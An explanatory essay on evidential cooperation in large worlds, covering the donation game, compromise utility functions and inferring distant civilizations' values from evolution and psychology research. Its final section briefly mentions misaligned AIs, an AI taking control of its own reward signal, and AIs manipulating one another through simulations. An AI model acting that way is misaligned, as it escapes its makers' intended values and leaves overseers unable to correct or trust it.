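# Inferring distant civilizations' values from evolutionary psychology in multiverse-wide superrationality

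## Why does cooperation across a multiverse depend on knowing what others value?

Evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL) is the idea that agents too far apart to ever affect each other can still gain by giving weight to each other's values. The argument takes one premise from physics, that very many reasoners exist beyond our reach, and one from decision theory, that a person's choice is evidence about what similar reasoners choose. Together they suggest that someone who helps a distant stranger's values has reason to expect more help for their own. Oesterheld (2017) developed the idea in detail in *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* and called it multiverse-wide superrationality (MSR). Later work, including Treutlein's *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023), calls it ECL, and the *Overview* by the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) gives MSR as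 the former name. Oesterheld uses "multiverse" broadly, for any universe or set of universes large enough to hold many agents out of our reach, including a single infinite space.

This kind of cooperation means helping people we cannot consult. Oesterheld thinks that evolutionary psychology and research on cultural evolution and human values can provide at least weak evidence about what they want. The way the cooperation works determines how good that evidence must be and whose values it must cover.

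### The donation game

Oesterheld starts from a game for twenty players who cannot communicate and who each care only about their own money. Each player sends in C, for cooperate, or D, for defect. Sending C adds $2 to the payoff of each of the other nineteen players, and sending D adds $5 to the sender's own. If all twenty cooperate, each gets 19 × $2 = $38, and if all defect, each gets $5. A lone defector gets the most, $43, and a lone cooperator gets nothing. Whatever the others do, D pays a player $5 more than C, so by standard game theory everyone should defect, and each player gets $5 instead of $38.

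Now suppose the other nineteen players are exact copies of you, each in the same situation. If brains work deterministically, you will all make the same choice. This rules out the $43 and $0 outcomes, so you each get $38 if you choose C and $5 if you choose D. The players don't need to communicate or otherwise influence one another. A copy who reads the letter in a different typeface or is better at basketball would presumably still make the same choice, but the correlation weakens as the differences begin to affect the reasoning itself. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter called cooperating on these grounds superrationality. A superrationalist is an agent who takes such correlations into account and cooperates because of them.

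In *Metamagical Themas* (1985), Hofstadter recounts trying a similar game on twenty friends in 1983, with payoffs of $57 each if everyone cooperated and $19 each if everyone defected. Fourteen defected and six cooperated, and he complained that the cooperators he heard from had the wrong reasons. One of them did not want a magazine to print that he had defected. The argument for superrationality therefore does not describe how people ordinarily decide, whatever its merits. Oesterheld accepts this and infers that the decisions of people who take superrationality seriously do not correlate strongly with those of the average person.

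Philosophers also dispute whether the argument is sound. Causal decision theorists consider only what an act causes, and most of them would defect even against a copy of themselves. Evidential decision theorists, who consider what an act is evidence for, would cooperate, as would followers of several newer theories. Oesterheld cites a survey of professional philosophers by Bourget and Chalmers in which about 30% gave the causal answer to Newcomb's problem, the standard test case, and about 20% gave the rival answer, on which ECL depends. Experiments cannot settle the dispute, because when two copies cooperate and prosper, the causal theorist can reply that the other copy would have cooperated anyway.

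### How strong the correlation has to be

Real agents are not copies. Take two agents, each of whom can either give the other a benefit *B* or keep a smaller benefit *c*. Write P(C|C) for the probability that the other cooperates given that the first does, and P(C|D) for the probability that the other cooperates given that the first defects. Cooperating then has an expected value of P(C|C) × *B*, and defecting has P(C|D) × *B* + *c*. Cooperation is the better bet when

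*B* > *c* / (P(C|C) − P(C|D)).

With perfect correlation, the denominator is 1, and *B* only has to exceed *c*. If each agent is 80% likely to match the other, the denominator is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, so *B* must exceed 5/3 of *c*. Giving up $3 then makes sense only if the other side gets more than $5. As the two probabilities approach each other, the threshold rises without limit.

In larger groups, cooperating can be worthwhile even if players' decisions are only weakly correlated. In the twenty-player game, if one player's cooperation raises each other player's chance of cooperating by *d*, that player gains an expected $38 × *d*, which exceeds the forgone $5 once *d* passes about 0.13. To illustrate the multiverse case, Oesterheld supposes that 99.99% of agents do not correlate with us at all. If a billion others remain, and our cooperating makes each of them 1% more likely to cooperate, we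 can expect ten million more cooperators. He thinks numbers this large are likely because several respectable theories in physics imply them, the least exotic being that space is infinite.

The argument for superrational cooperation is also stronger with distant civilizations, because nobody has a report on what they decided. Oesterheld imagines a postal worker who reliably tells a player that eighteen of the other nineteen are going to defect. After that, the player's own choice is hardly evidence of what the others will do. People on Earth often have such information about each other, or they meet repeatedly and can reward and punish, so superrationality matters little among them. Unfortunately, the isolation that lets our choices remain evidence about those of distant civilizations also makes it hard to find out what those civilizations want.

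### The compromise utility function

In the donation game everyone wants money, so a cooperator knows what to give. In another of Oesterheld's examples, the players have different tastes. Three players who reason similarly own cakes and can send pieces to one another, but cannot talk. The first likes vanilla twice as much as strawberry and owns one cake of each. The second likes strawberry four times as much as vanilla and owns three vanilla cakes. The third likes both equally and owns one strawberry cake. All three gain if the first ends up with one strawberry and two vanilla, the second with one strawberry, and the third with two vanilla. If they didn't know each other's tastes, they could find this trade only by luck, even if they meant well. Even if they did know, infinitely many other divisions would also leave everyone better off, so they would need a common rule for choosing one.

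Oesterheld's rule is a compromise utility function, a weighted sum of the utility functions of all the cooperators:

u* = λ₁u₁ + λ₂u₂ + … + λₙuₙ.

Here each *u* scores outcomes by one agent's values, and each λ is that agent's weight. A theorem by the economist John Harsanyi implies that the compromise must be a weighted sum if it ranks one prospect at least as high as another whenever every cooperator likes the first at least as much as the second. Each agent maximizes this sum in their own part of the multiverse, and they can do so without coordinating as long as everyone's utility adds up across regions, as a total utilitarian's does. Utility would not add up this way for someone who wants a certain theorem proved somewhere but doesn't value a second proof. Treutlein shows that all cooperators must maximize the same weighted sum to reach a Pareto optimal outcome, in which no one can be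 made better off without making someone else worse off.

Oesterheld argues that people should not give their own values extra weight, though he has no general proof. If two agents each favor themselves, each will sometimes keep a benefit when they could have given the other a slightly larger one, and both end up worse off over time. In his simplest model, every agent can either keep a benefit *b* or give *b′* to each of *k* randomly chosen cooperators, and all choose alike. Cooperating is better whenever *k* × *b′* > *b*, with no extra weight for one's own values. If strangers' values count as much as one's own, being wrong about theirs does as much harm as being wrong about one's own.

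The weights are hard to set because utility has no natural unit, and how to set them remains in dispute. Multiplying one agent's utility function by 100 changes none of that agent's choices, yet it makes that function dominate the sum. Oesterheld would like weights that give every participant the same expected gain, and he finds it promising to scale the functions so that their variances match. Treutlein objects that this normalization can leave some agents worse off than they would be with no compromise. He prefers to treat the problem as bargaining and suggests the Nash bargaining solution, which picks the outcome with the largest product of everyone's gains over having no deal.

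The compromise also requires an estimate of how common each value system is. CLR's *Commenting on MSR, Part 1*, a shorter account of the idea, has cooperators weigh value systems in proportion to their prevalence in the compromise. Treutlein's model makes the dependence explicit. Call a value system together with its circumstances a type, and let p(t′|t) be the probability that an agent of type t assigns to some other agent's being of type t′. A deal benefits type t when

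the sum, over all other types t′, of p(t′|t) × (t's gain from t′ cooperating) ≥ p(t|t) × (t's loss from its own type cooperating).

An agent who is certain that everyone shares its values has nobody to trade with. If the agent thinks others might have different values, the gains from trade can fall faster than the probability it assigns to them. In one of Treutlein's two-type examples, where utility grows with the square root of resources, the gains shrink roughly with the square of the probability assigned to the other type, so halving that probability leaves about a quarter of the gains. They shrink more slowly when utility grows with the logarithm of resources.

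The estimate need not cover everyone. Oesterheld would leave out agents who do not cooperate superrationally, since every superrationalist can see that this rule will never exclude them. Excluding some superrationalists as well is risky, because doing so is evidence that others are excluding us. Cooperation also does not require a partner who can return the favor, since a civilization may help one value system and receive help from the adherents of another. One therefore needs to know the values of distant superrationalists, which may differ from those of their neighbors.

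### Why superrationalists should disagree about values

If everyone who reasoned this way also wanted the same things, they would have little to trade. Some moral realists, who hold that moral facts are as objective as scientific ones, expect any rational inquirer to eventually discover them. If they are right, agents with the right decision theory might also converge on the right morality.

Oesterheld doubts that superrational agents must share values. Several rival decision theories support superrationality, so agents need not have found the single correct one. He also notes that Eliezer Yudkowsky and Brian Tomasik agree that non-causal considerations matter but hold very different values. Two people from one intellectual circle are weak evidence about a multiverse. His stronger argument is that a decision theory tells an agent how to pursue its goals, whatever they are. In a donation game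 among twenty pure sadists, whose payoffs are hours in which to torture someone, each player's reasoning can exactly match a kind person's. The instrumentally rational choice for each is to cooperate, which increases the total amount of torture, while the morally right choice would be to defect.

The sadist example shows that agents can share a decision theory without sharing values. It does not show how often this happens, and Oesterheld allows that values and decision theory may correlate in practice, though he thinks it very unlikely that they correlate strongly enough to undermine the argument. DiGiovanni (2025), in *Why Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds might not be action-guiding*, is more pessimistic. He sketches a model of decision-making on which agents' decisions plausibly correlate much more with those of agents who share their values than with those of agents who do not.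 This would weaken the case for cooperating, because when agents who share one's values all cooperate, those values lose the resources they give away, and they gain little in return if agents with other values are barely more likely to cooperate too. CLR had already called it far from trivial to assume that one's decision predicts the decisions of agents with different goals. The sadist example cannot settle whether it does, because the example stipulates the correlation.

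### Who can take part

Some superrationalists have values that rule them out of any compromise. Oesterheld lists five conditions that a participant has to meet:

1. They care to some extent about states of the world, and not only about their own actions or states of mind.
2. They care about what happens in parts of the multiverse where other cooperators may live.
3. Other superrationalists can infer and understand their values in enough detail.
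4. Others have some power to promote those values.
5. Everyone does better under the compromise than without it.

Humans mostly meet the first condition. In the Bourget and Chalmers survey, only 23.6% of philosophers called themselves consequentialists, people who judge acts by their outcomes, but 68.2% would divert the trolley in the standard dilemma, killing one person to save five. Humans care less reliably about faraway places. Most people in rich countries would rescue a child from a nearby pond, yet they give little to charity and prefer local causes when they do. Evolutionary psychology is supposed to help with the third condition. Yudkowsky's thesis of the fragility of value is directly relevant to that condition, because it holds that missing a small part of a value system can ruin an outcome by that system's standards.

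Oesterheld illustrates the fourth with the Namuhs, an invented species with art, science, humor and advanced research in decision theory. They think about acausal cooperation more readily than humans do. But their bodies need slightly different laws of physics, so no Namuh could exist in our part of the multiverse, and they care only about Namuhs, excluding simulated ones. Nobody here can do anything for them, however strongly their decisions correlate with ours. If the Namuhs instead cared about all conscious beings, and humans met their criteria for consciousness, this obstacle would disappear.

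The last condition fails when interests directly conflict. For example, a queen who wants only paperclips and a king who wants only staples each rule a universe with a hundred tons of steel. Any steel that one ruler uses for the other's product can't be used for their own, so if both are equally good at making either product, they have no reason to trade. Oesterheld expects such cases to be rare because most resources serve some goals better than others and many goals are compatible. For example, a society can be both happy and virtuous.

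### Which preferences count

Oesterheld holds that the only preferences of a suitable partner that matter for cooperation are those that guide the partner's actions, concern consequences and apply to distant things. He sees no need to separate moral preferences from the rest. People act on both, and a cooperator who honors only the preferences of others that seem moral has evidence that others will treat the cooperator's own preferences the same way.

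An agent's far values are its preferences about distant things, which can differ from its preferences about its own surroundings. For example, many people who favor legal cannabis would be uncomfortable if their daughter started smoking it regularly. Almost all the other cooperators are extremely far from us, so their far values cover our part of the multiverse, and how they want their friends to behave doesn't matter here. This makes their values easier to infer in one respect, because we can ignore most of the details of daily life on their planets.

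Knowing what others value is harder when their stated preferences rest on mistakes. Oesterheld describes a thirsty woman who asks to drink from a glass that, unknown to her, contains poison. Most people would refuse her because she would not want the drink if she knew. Idealizing a preference means replacing what someone wants with what they would want after an improvement such as learning a missing fact. Missing facts are the easy case. Moral arguments also change minds, but some persuade by something like trickery, and their order matters. Schwitzgebel and Cushman found in 2012 that even philosophers judge thought experiments differently depending on which they meet first. An agent might therefore have several idealized selves that disagree. Oesterheld proposes idealizing others' values only in ways they would approve of. He admits that this solves the problem only in theory, since it seems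 very difficult to find out which procedures distant agents would accept.

People who don't know what others value may be tempted to substitute their own opinions. Oesterheld calls this "superrationalizing", which means using the language of cooperation to justify what one already wanted to do. He gives himself as an example. He strongly prioritizes preventing suffering, and he can easily imagine that deep ecologists would support intervening in nature, or even destroying habitats, if they only thought harder about the suffering of wild animals. But an environmentalist elsewhere could just as easily decide that Oesterheld had never properly contemplated the beauty of nature, and then spread wilderness to other planets on his behalf.

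## How does Oesterheld infer alien values from evolution?

Oesterheld sees two ways to get evidence about what distant superrationalists value. One is to treat people on Earth, ideally those who already cooperate superrationally, as a sample. The other is to study the processes that give agents their values, mainly biological and cultural evolution, and work out what values those processes would produce on other planets.

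Generalizing from human values is unreliable because humans are a single species with very few superrationalists, and most superrationalists elsewhere may be nothing like them. A good enough model of how values arise would be sufficient in principle, but Oesterheld thinks evolution is probably very hard to predict. He therefore suggests combining the two approaches by taking a value that humans hold and asking whether biological and cultural evolution systematically favor it. If they do, the value is probably common in the multiverse, but if humans hold it by accident, it is probably rare.

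Starting from human values makes the problem manageable, but it means that values no human holds are never tested. Oesterheld thinks superrationalists will eventually need a way to come up with such values, but he does not have one. He also warns against just-so stories, which are plausible but untested explanations of why a trait had to evolve. The danger is serious here because the researcher already knows that humans have the trait and, with some ingenuity, can find a reason why any intelligent species would. He refers readers to David Buss's textbook *Evolutionary Psychology*, which describes ways to test evolutionary hypotheses, such as comparing species or cultures that live under different conditions. Researchers cannot compare life on different planets, so claims about aliens have to rest on patterns that hold across many lineages on Earth.

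### The missing argument about biological evolution

The paper's section on biological evolution, 3.4.2, is two short paragraphs long and does not derive any values. In the first, Oesterheld reasons that almost all inhabitants of the multiverse either evolved or descend from agents that did, so knowledge of evolution can help predict their values. In the second, he refers readers to books by Steven Pinker, Steve Stewart-Williams, Joshua Greene, Robert Axelrod and Buss.

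Oesterheld gives pieces of an argument elsewhere in the paper. He describes preferences as tools for increasing an organism's fitness, which evolve separately as they become useful. Most organisms avoid harm and seek food, but holding a grudge is only useful to social animals that can remember and recognize whoever wronged them. Values that evolved piecemeal are unlikely to form a coherent whole, so he expects other civilizations' moralities to be as messy as ours. He is also reasonably confident that many extraterrestrials care about satisfying the preferences of some other agents, such as innocent ones who can reciprocate. For this he cites Axelrod, Buss and the biologist Robert Trivers, among others. He doesn't spell out the steps, but they probably go roughly like this.

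Trivers argued in 1971 that natural selection can favor costly help to unrelated individuals if the helper is likely to get help in return. Axelrod studied the same problem with computer tournaments of the repeated prisoner's dilemma. The winner was tit for tat, a strategy that cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move. Suppose that helping costs *c* and gives the other player a larger benefit *b*, and that after each round the two meet again with probability *w*. Two players using tit for tat each gain *b* − *c* per round, for an expected total of (*b* − *c*)/(1 − *w*). Someone who always defects against tit for tat gets *b* once and nothing afterwards. Reciprocating does at least as well when

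(*b* − *c*)/(1 − *w*) ≥ *b*, which simplifies to *w* ≥ *c*/*b*.

If the recipient of help gains three times what the helper loses, the chance of meeting again has to be at least one in three. This condition can hold in any species, on Earth or elsewhere, whose members meet repeatedly, recognize each other and can help each other at little loss to themselves. A species that builds a civilization probably lives like that. This is an argument from convergent evolution, the independent appearance of similar traits in lineages that face similar problems. *Cooperative Evolutionary Pressure and Diminishing Returns Might Explain the Fermi Paradox* (2024) also argues that cooperativeness is often adaptive, citing reputation and indirect reciprocity, in which those who help others get help from third parties.

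The inequality shows that reciprocity can last once it is common, but not that it has to appear. In a population where everyone defects, a lone reciprocator gains nothing. Axelrod argued that a small cluster of reciprocators can spread if its members deal with each other often enough.

Inferring values from behavior is harder, because an animal could return favors without caring about anyone. Trivers thought that in humans, emotions such as gratitude, sympathy and guilt regulate the exchange of favors, which would explain why people came to value fair partners for their own sake. Aliens might exchange favors with quite different motives.

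### What humans want for distant societies

Only far values matter for the compromise, and Oesterheld found almost no research on how people care about alien civilizations. He therefore turned to construal level theory, developed by the psychologists Yaacov Trope and Nira Liberman. It holds that people think more abstractly about things that are further away in time or space, more socially distant, or less likely. A year before a friend's wedding, you might think about the couple's love for each other, and the day before it, about what to wear. If every kind of distance has this effect, studies of how people think about the year 2050 can provide some evidence about how they would think about aliens.

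Trope and Liberman offer a functional explanation that could apply to other species. An animal needs details about things nearby, but for remote things it needs to keep track of the features that will not change. Oesterheld infers that the two modes of thought evolved separately, with the concrete one probably first, since any animal has to handle its immediate surroundings. Toolmaking, language and farming all require some abstraction, so a species that builds a civilization would probably have both modes. He adds that abstract values mainly concern the central features of a situation, which would make them less fragile and easier for someone with only a rough idea of them to serve.

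The evidence for the theory has become much weaker since he wrote. *Effects of Psychological Distance on Mental Abstraction* (Calderon, Mac Giolla and colleagues, 2025) tested all four kinds of distance in 78 labs, with 11,775 participants from 27 countries and regions. Participants imagined everyday activities and chose between a concrete description of how each is done and an abstract description of why. For locking a door, the choice was between putting a key in the lock and securing the house. Imagining the activities next year instead of tomorrow raised abstraction by 0.08 standard deviations, compared with 0.92 in the original study. The effects of distance in space (0.04, compared with 0.55 originally) and of unlikely events (0.03) did not differ reliably from zero. Participants described socially distant people less abstractly, contrary to the theory, but this effect disappeared once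 the researchers accounted for the abstract answers sounding more flattering.

Defenders of the theory dispute these results. *The Effect of Psychological Distance on Level of Construal*, a commentary on the project, attributes them to inattentive participants, poor translations and weak or confusing manipulations, and reports a new study that did find an effect of time. About 17% of the participants had failed a comprehension check, though Calderon and colleagues found that excluding them barely changed the estimates. The project also relied on a single questionnaire, which covers only part of what the theory means by abstraction. But *Empirical Audit of Construal Level Theory* (2025), a separate project, describes repeating 20 randomly selected studies with samples two and a half times the original size, and 19 failed to replicate.

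Temporal distance may well have a small effect. People also clearly treat distant beings differently from near ones. Syropoulos, Law and Young (2024) note that moral regard typically declines with social distance, from family and friends to animals and members of other groups. The distinction between near and far values therefore does not depend on construal level theory, but inferring the effects of one kind of distance from those of another does require something like it. Without such a theory, attitudes to the year 2050 are a poor guide to attitudes to aliens, and there is much less reason to hope that far values are simpler to describe.

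Oesterheld's main source for the content of these far values is a study of how people imagine the future. Bain, Hornsey and colleagues (2013), in *Collective futures*, had 595 people in eight studies imagine society in 2050 after a single change. In the first three studies the change was success against climate change, looser abortion laws or legal marijuana, and in the other five it was more power for some religious group. Participants rated how this society would differ from today's in its problems, its development, and its people's values and character. The researchers then compared these ratings with what participants supported now, such as voting for a Muslim politician. Only expected benevolence, meaning how warm and moral people would be, was consistently associated with present support across the topics. Oesterheld mistakenly includes competence in benevolence, but the study measured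 competence separately.

Oesterheld finds the result surprising, since he knows of no moral philosophers who explicitly discuss what he calls "virtue consequentialism", the view that we should aim to make people more virtuous. He also suspects participants may have used benevolence as a stand-in for something else, such as welfare, because nobody asked them how well off the future society would be overall. "Benevolence" is also vague, and a devout Jain and a devout Salafist Muslim would probably interpret it differently. The causation could also run backwards, with people imagining a kinder future under legal marijuana because they already favor legalizing it.

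In later studies, benevolence stood out less. Milfont, Bain and colleagues (2014), in *Examining How Projections About the Future of Society*, repeated the climate version in Brazil with 162 students and 180 members of the public. Benevolence did not independently predict willingness to act in either group. Expected competence did so among the students, and expected economic and social development did so among the public. Ratings of benevolence and competence were so closely correlated, at 0.74 and 0.83, that their effects were hard to separate in samples of this size.

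Bain, Milfont and colleagues found more favorable results in a much larger study, *How the co-benefits of addressing climate change can motivate action*, which surveyed 6,059 people in 24 countries. Expecting a more benevolent society and expecting a more developed one were each about as strongly related to people's motivation to act as believing that climate change is important. The relationship with benevolence was more consistent across countries than the one with development. Oesterheld cites this study as a similar finding, but it supports a weaker claim than the original, that a kinder society is one of the things people widely want. We would at least expect a value that does not depend on local history to be consistent across cultures. A 2025 review, *Collective future thinking in cultural dynamics*, likewise concludes that people around the world act to make their future communities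 more cohesive, despite considerable differences between countries.

### How superrationalists may differ from their neighbors

The compromise includes only superrationalists, so even perfect knowledge of human far values would not be quite what it needs. Superrationalists probably resemble the rest of their species biologically but may differ culturally. Oesterheld therefore uses cultural evolution, or how ideas and customs spread and change, to guess which values tend to accompany superrationality. People whose values are unusual in their own civilization have more to gain from cooperating, so they have more reason to be interested in it. The idea is also strange and has little practical use without a multiverse, so it should appeal more to open-minded people who care about knowledge for its own sake. People used to thinking of goals as utility functions, such as game theorists and AI researchers,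 may find it easier to see that agents can trade across universes.

These guesses are hard to check because too few people reason superrationally for a proper survey. Oesterheld first uses Bourget and Chalmers's survey of philosophers to see which views correlate with the non-causal answer to Newcomb's problem. The strongest correlation he reports for that answer, 0.15, is with regarding one's own work as Wittgensteinian, and it accounts for about 2% of the variation. Philosophers who gave the causal answer were slightly more likely to be atheists and scientific realists. Correlations with answers to the trolley problem, which might have revealed something about moral views, were too weak for him to report.

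Surveys of LessWrong, an online forum on rationality that Yudkowsky founded, gave clearer results. In 2012 and 2013 its members favored the non-causal answer about ten to one, and in 2009 most said they would cooperate with each other in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. Surveys of LessWrong and related communities also found that members were overwhelmingly liberal, often consequentialist, and more concerned about animals than the average person in a rich Western country. But members have read many of the same essays and argued with one another for years, and two of the newer decision theories grew out of the forum's discussions. Their liberalism may accompany their decision theory only because of who happened to join. Oesterheld mentions research suggesting that people who see themselves as similar to others, which should make superrationality more appealing, are more likely to be conservative.

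Early adopters may also be a poor guide to those who come later. Computer users in 1970 needed technical skills that most people lacked, and ordinary people later outnumbered them. If superrationality spreads widely, here or elsewhere, the typical superrationalist may resemble the typical member of the species more than today's enthusiasts do, though Oesterheld does not expect superrationality to become as popular as computers. He regards all of this as very weak evidence about what belongs in the compromise.

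### Fairness and loyalty compared

Oesterheld never applies the full method to any one value, but he provides enough material to try it on two values, concern for those who reciprocate fairly and loyalty to one's own group.

The psychologists Jonathan Haidt and Craig Joseph proposed moral foundations theory, which divides morality into care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. Haidt and his colleagues found that American liberals mainly stress care and fairness, while social conservatives tend to embrace all five.

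Evolution also seems likely to favor both fairness and loyalty. The reciprocity argument gives a reason to expect this for fairness. Selection plausibly favors loyalty wherever groups compete, since a group whose members stand by one another has an advantage over one whose members desert. Loyalty is also widespread among humans. *Our roots run deep* reports that across societies people take pride in their community's ancestry and celebrate what is distinctive about its history. We should therefore expect loyal aliens as well as fair ones, and the evolutionary test alone does not distinguish between the two values.

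Loyalty and concern for fair reciprocators differ in what they would lead an alien to want from us. A loyal alien cares about a particular clan or nation that has no members here, so encouraging people on Earth to be loyal to their own countries does nothing for that alien. Greene makes a similar point about American conservatives, who in his view respect the authorities of their own tribe and not authority in general. Concern for fair reciprocators covers anyone who behaves that way, which can include beings on Earth, so an alien who wants cooperative beings to fare well everywhere has a preference we can satisfy.

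The weakest part of the inference is the claim that concern for others extends everywhere. Reciprocity explains why an animal would come to care about partners who can repay it, but we can never repay anyone in another part of the multiverse. In humans, such concern can extend to strangers but usually fades with distance. The comparison therefore supports only the conditional prediction that if distant superrationalists care at all about what happens to beings here, they are more likely to care about fairness among those beings than about any particular group's success.

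### What the paper predicts

The safest prediction is that extraterrestrials will care less than humans do about the Bible or the United States. Oesterheld also thinks that universalist values, which a large fraction of superrationalists share, may become somewhat more important to every cooperator, though he does not consider this entirely clear.

A compromise among agents tends to favor the concerns they share. If ten agents each put half their weight on everyone's welfare and half on the glory of their own flag, a compromise that weights the agents equally gives welfare 10 × 0.5 = 5 and each flag 0.5. The flags together still count for 5, but a single act can rarely serve all of them, so effort spent on welfare usually goes much further. Unshared values also tend to have opponents. Many people like Marxism and many dislike it, so its net weight might not be positive.

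Not all values fit this simple sum. Someone may care almost exclusively about their own well-being until it reaches a certain level, and only then about shared concerns. Agents with only unshared concerns would lose from a shift toward shared ones, so they would have no reason to join.

Of the moral foundations, Oesterheld concludes that care and fairness are universalist, and that loyalty, authority and sanctity mostly are not. But a Christian conservative may approve of parental authority even when the parents are Muslims or extraterrestrials, and a wish to leave nature untouched may extend to other planets. Many people also want other cultures to keep their traditions, though this preference is usually weak, and few would want human sacrifice to continue to preserve a tradition. People also disagree about what is fair. A progressive may find unequal wealth unfair, while a libertarian finds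 redistribution unfair. Still, he thinks almost everyone recognizes many kinds of unfairness as bad.

His prediction about benevolence is more tentative. If humans mainly want distant societies to be kind and moral, and other evolved species share this preference, then many cooperators would want people here to be kinder. Oesterheld considered the research too preliminary to significantly affect what anyone does. The later studies give little reason for more confidence, since they often found that development mattered as much as benevolence.

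## Does the inference survive radically alien minds and civilizations run by AI?

The argument from evolution assumes that minds elsewhere arose roughly as ours did, and that those minds or their descendants still control their civilizations. But aliens may have evolved under conditions that produce quite different values, and many civilizations may have lost control to machines that never evolved.

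### Evolution on other planets

Every organism biologists have studied comes from Earth and, as far as anyone knows, from one common ancestor. Squid and vertebrates evolved their camera-like eyes separately, but they inherited much of the same biochemistry, so even the best cases of convergent evolution are not wholly independent. Human civilization is the only one we know of. The paleontologist Stephen Jay Gould argued that if the history of life ran again from an early point, chance would lead to a different outcome. Simon Conway Morris, another paleontologist, concluded from the many cases of convergence that evolution would tend to produce something like human intelligence again.

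In *The Zoologist's Guide to the Galaxy*, the zoologist Arik Kershenbaum expects natural selection to operate everywhere, so that aliens too will have to compete, avoid predators, move, sense and communicate. How they do these things depends much more on local conditions. If the same is true of values, we can be fairly confident that a social species has some way of dealing with cheats, and much less confident that it feels anything like guilt.

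In *The Descent of Man* (1871), Charles Darwin suggested that a conscience formed under different conditions might approve of acts that ours condemns. He thought that people raised exactly as hive bees are would still have a conscience, but unmarried females would consider it a sacred duty to kill their brothers, mothers would try to kill their fertile daughters, and nobody would think of interfering.

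A rule that the biologist William Hamilton worked out in the 1960s explains why kinship has such effects. Selection favors helping a relative when

*r* × *b* > *c*,

where *c* is the cost to the helper, *b* is the benefit to the relative, and *r* measures how closely the two are related. For human siblings *r* is 1/2, so a sacrifice has to bring the sibling more than twice what it costs. In a species that reproduces by cloning, *r* is 1 and any net gain is enough, so intelligent clones might accept the death of one member far more calmly than we do. A species that scatters its eggs in the sea and never meets its relatives may have no family feeling at all.

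The condition for reciprocity, that the chance of meeting again be at least *c*/*b*, does not depend on relatedness, *r*. It could therefore hold in all of these species, which makes reciprocity a safer guess about aliens than parental love. Reciprocity also does not require minds like ours. *Cooperative Evolutionary Pressure and Diminishing Returns Might Explain the Fermi Paradox* points out that evolutionary game theory helps explain cooperation among rats and even among cells. But the theory does not specify who the partners are. If whole colonies trade favors, their members may care a lot about fairness between colonies and very little about any individual.

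Finnveden's *Implications of ECL* (2023) relies on very basic guesses about aliens. He suggests that they probably prefer more space to less, and cooperative neighbors to aggressive ones. He is more confident about things that some humans value, because humans are proof that an evolved species can come to value them. This supports Oesterheld's decision to start from human values, though a single example cannot show how common a value is.

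### When a guess is nearly right

Basic guesses about aliens' values may not be enough if value is fragile. In one of Yudkowsky's examples, a civilization with every human value except our dislike of repetition might fill the future with one wonderful experience, replayed forever. By human standards, almost everything worthwhile would be missing. Someone trying to help distant aliens could likewise get most of their values right and still produce nothing they want.

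Oesterheld replies that the damage depends on how superrationalists' value systems are distributed in the space of possible value systems, where neighboring systems differ only slightly. If they form small clusters scattered across a vast empty space, an attempt to help that narrowly misses its target helps nobody. If they fill a compact region, an attempt that misses one value system hits another, and because the compromise includes all of them, the miss does little harm.

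Suppose there are 1,000 equally common value systems and an act helps only those it matches exactly. If they are scattered among a million possibilities, an act that matches one possibility at random has a 1 in 1,000 chance of helping someone. If they all fall within a region of 1,250 possibilities, and the act matches a random one in that region, the chance is 80%. The chance of helping therefore depends on how densely existing value systems fill the region the act falls in.

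Nobody knows how values are distributed across civilizations, but the argument from evolution affects the answer. If similar selection pressures act on every planet, they should make values more alike, while accidents of biology and history should make them differ. So if Oesterheld's inference from evolution is sound, the fragility of value is also less of a threat to it. Darwin's example of the bees suggests that values might form several clusters, and we could easily aim for the wrong one.

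Finnveden, in *How ECL changes the value of interventions that broadly benefit distant civilizations*, makes a numerical guess about the overlap. He leaves out civilizations that care only about their own surroundings and those run by misaligned AI. He thinks there is a one-third chance that he will end up with fairly simple values, such as a form of utilitarianism concerned only with pleasure, and that a third of the remaining civilizations would then care about the same thing. Otherwise his values will be complex and depend on accidents of human evolution, and he would value benefits to another civilization at 10% of benefits to his own. The average is

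1/3 × 1/3 + 2/3 × 0.10 ≈ 0.18.

Finnveden calls his numbers terrible, and they are not based on data. But the calculation shows how much the total depends on whether values are simple. The case with simple values contributes more than 60% of the total, although he considers it only half as likely as the other case.

A future may need many specifically human ingredients to be good, but suffering alone may be enough to make it bad. Finnveden notes that many more aliens might therefore share our concern about suffering than our picture of a good life. If ten times as many shared that concern, but their decisions correlated with ours half as strongly, the case for work against suffering would become five times as strong. He had thought less about this implication than about the others he lists. Evolutionary reasoning supports the idea only in part, because an animal can avoid its own pain without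 caring about pain elsewhere, let alone in another part of the multiverse.

### Civilizations run by AI

In *Values and non-causal reasoning of superintelligent AIs*, a companion note to his paper, Oesterheld expects many long-lasting civilizations to build AI more intelligent than themselves, because evolved minds are hard to maintain and improve. Bostrom's *AI creation and the cosmic host* includes superintelligences among the beings whose preferences might dominate the cosmos. If such machines hold most of the power, studying evolution might mainly help us understand minds that no longer make the decisions.

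How much this matters depends on whether the AIs share their makers' values. An AI that pursues its makers' goals adds no new values to the compromise, so Finnveden counts it with the species that built it. He calls an AI "misaligned" only if its values differ greatly from what its makers intended. He also doubts that civilizations run by misaligned AIs greatly outnumber those guided by evolved values. If he is right, AI limits the inference from evolution, but the inference still applies to a large share of civilizations.

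Oesterheld thinks an AI's values are determined by what its creators value and what they are technically able to build. Because evolved values are complex, most creators may fail to transfer them in full. Some might program in a simple approximation, and others might have the AI learn their values indirectly. Because values are fragile, even a close approximation is dangerous, though it would at least be related to something that evolved.

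Other failures would remove the connection altogether. An AI that learns to control its own reward signal (wireheading) might care little about the rest of the multiverse and so not be part of the compromise. Oesterheld also considers AIs that manipulate one another through simulations. If an AI suspects that another AI is simulating it, it may start doing what the other AI wants. Value systems that permit such manipulation would then control more resources than otherwise expected. He concludes that each technical problem affects AI values differently, and that AI safety was too young a field for anyone to predict how those values would differ from the values of evolved beings.

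Even if we knew what distant AIs wanted, cooperating with them might be a poor bargain. Designed minds may reason quite differently from evolved ones, so our choices may be only weak evidence about theirs. Suppose that an AI cooperates with probability 0.55 if we do and 0.45 if we don't. By the threshold from the two-agent case, the benefit has to exceed the cost by a factor of

1 / (0.55 − 0.45) = 10,

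compared with 5/3 when each agent is 80% likely to match the other. Uncertainty about values raises the bar further. If only one in five attempts to help succeeds on either side, each success has to be worth more than fifty times what an attempt costs.

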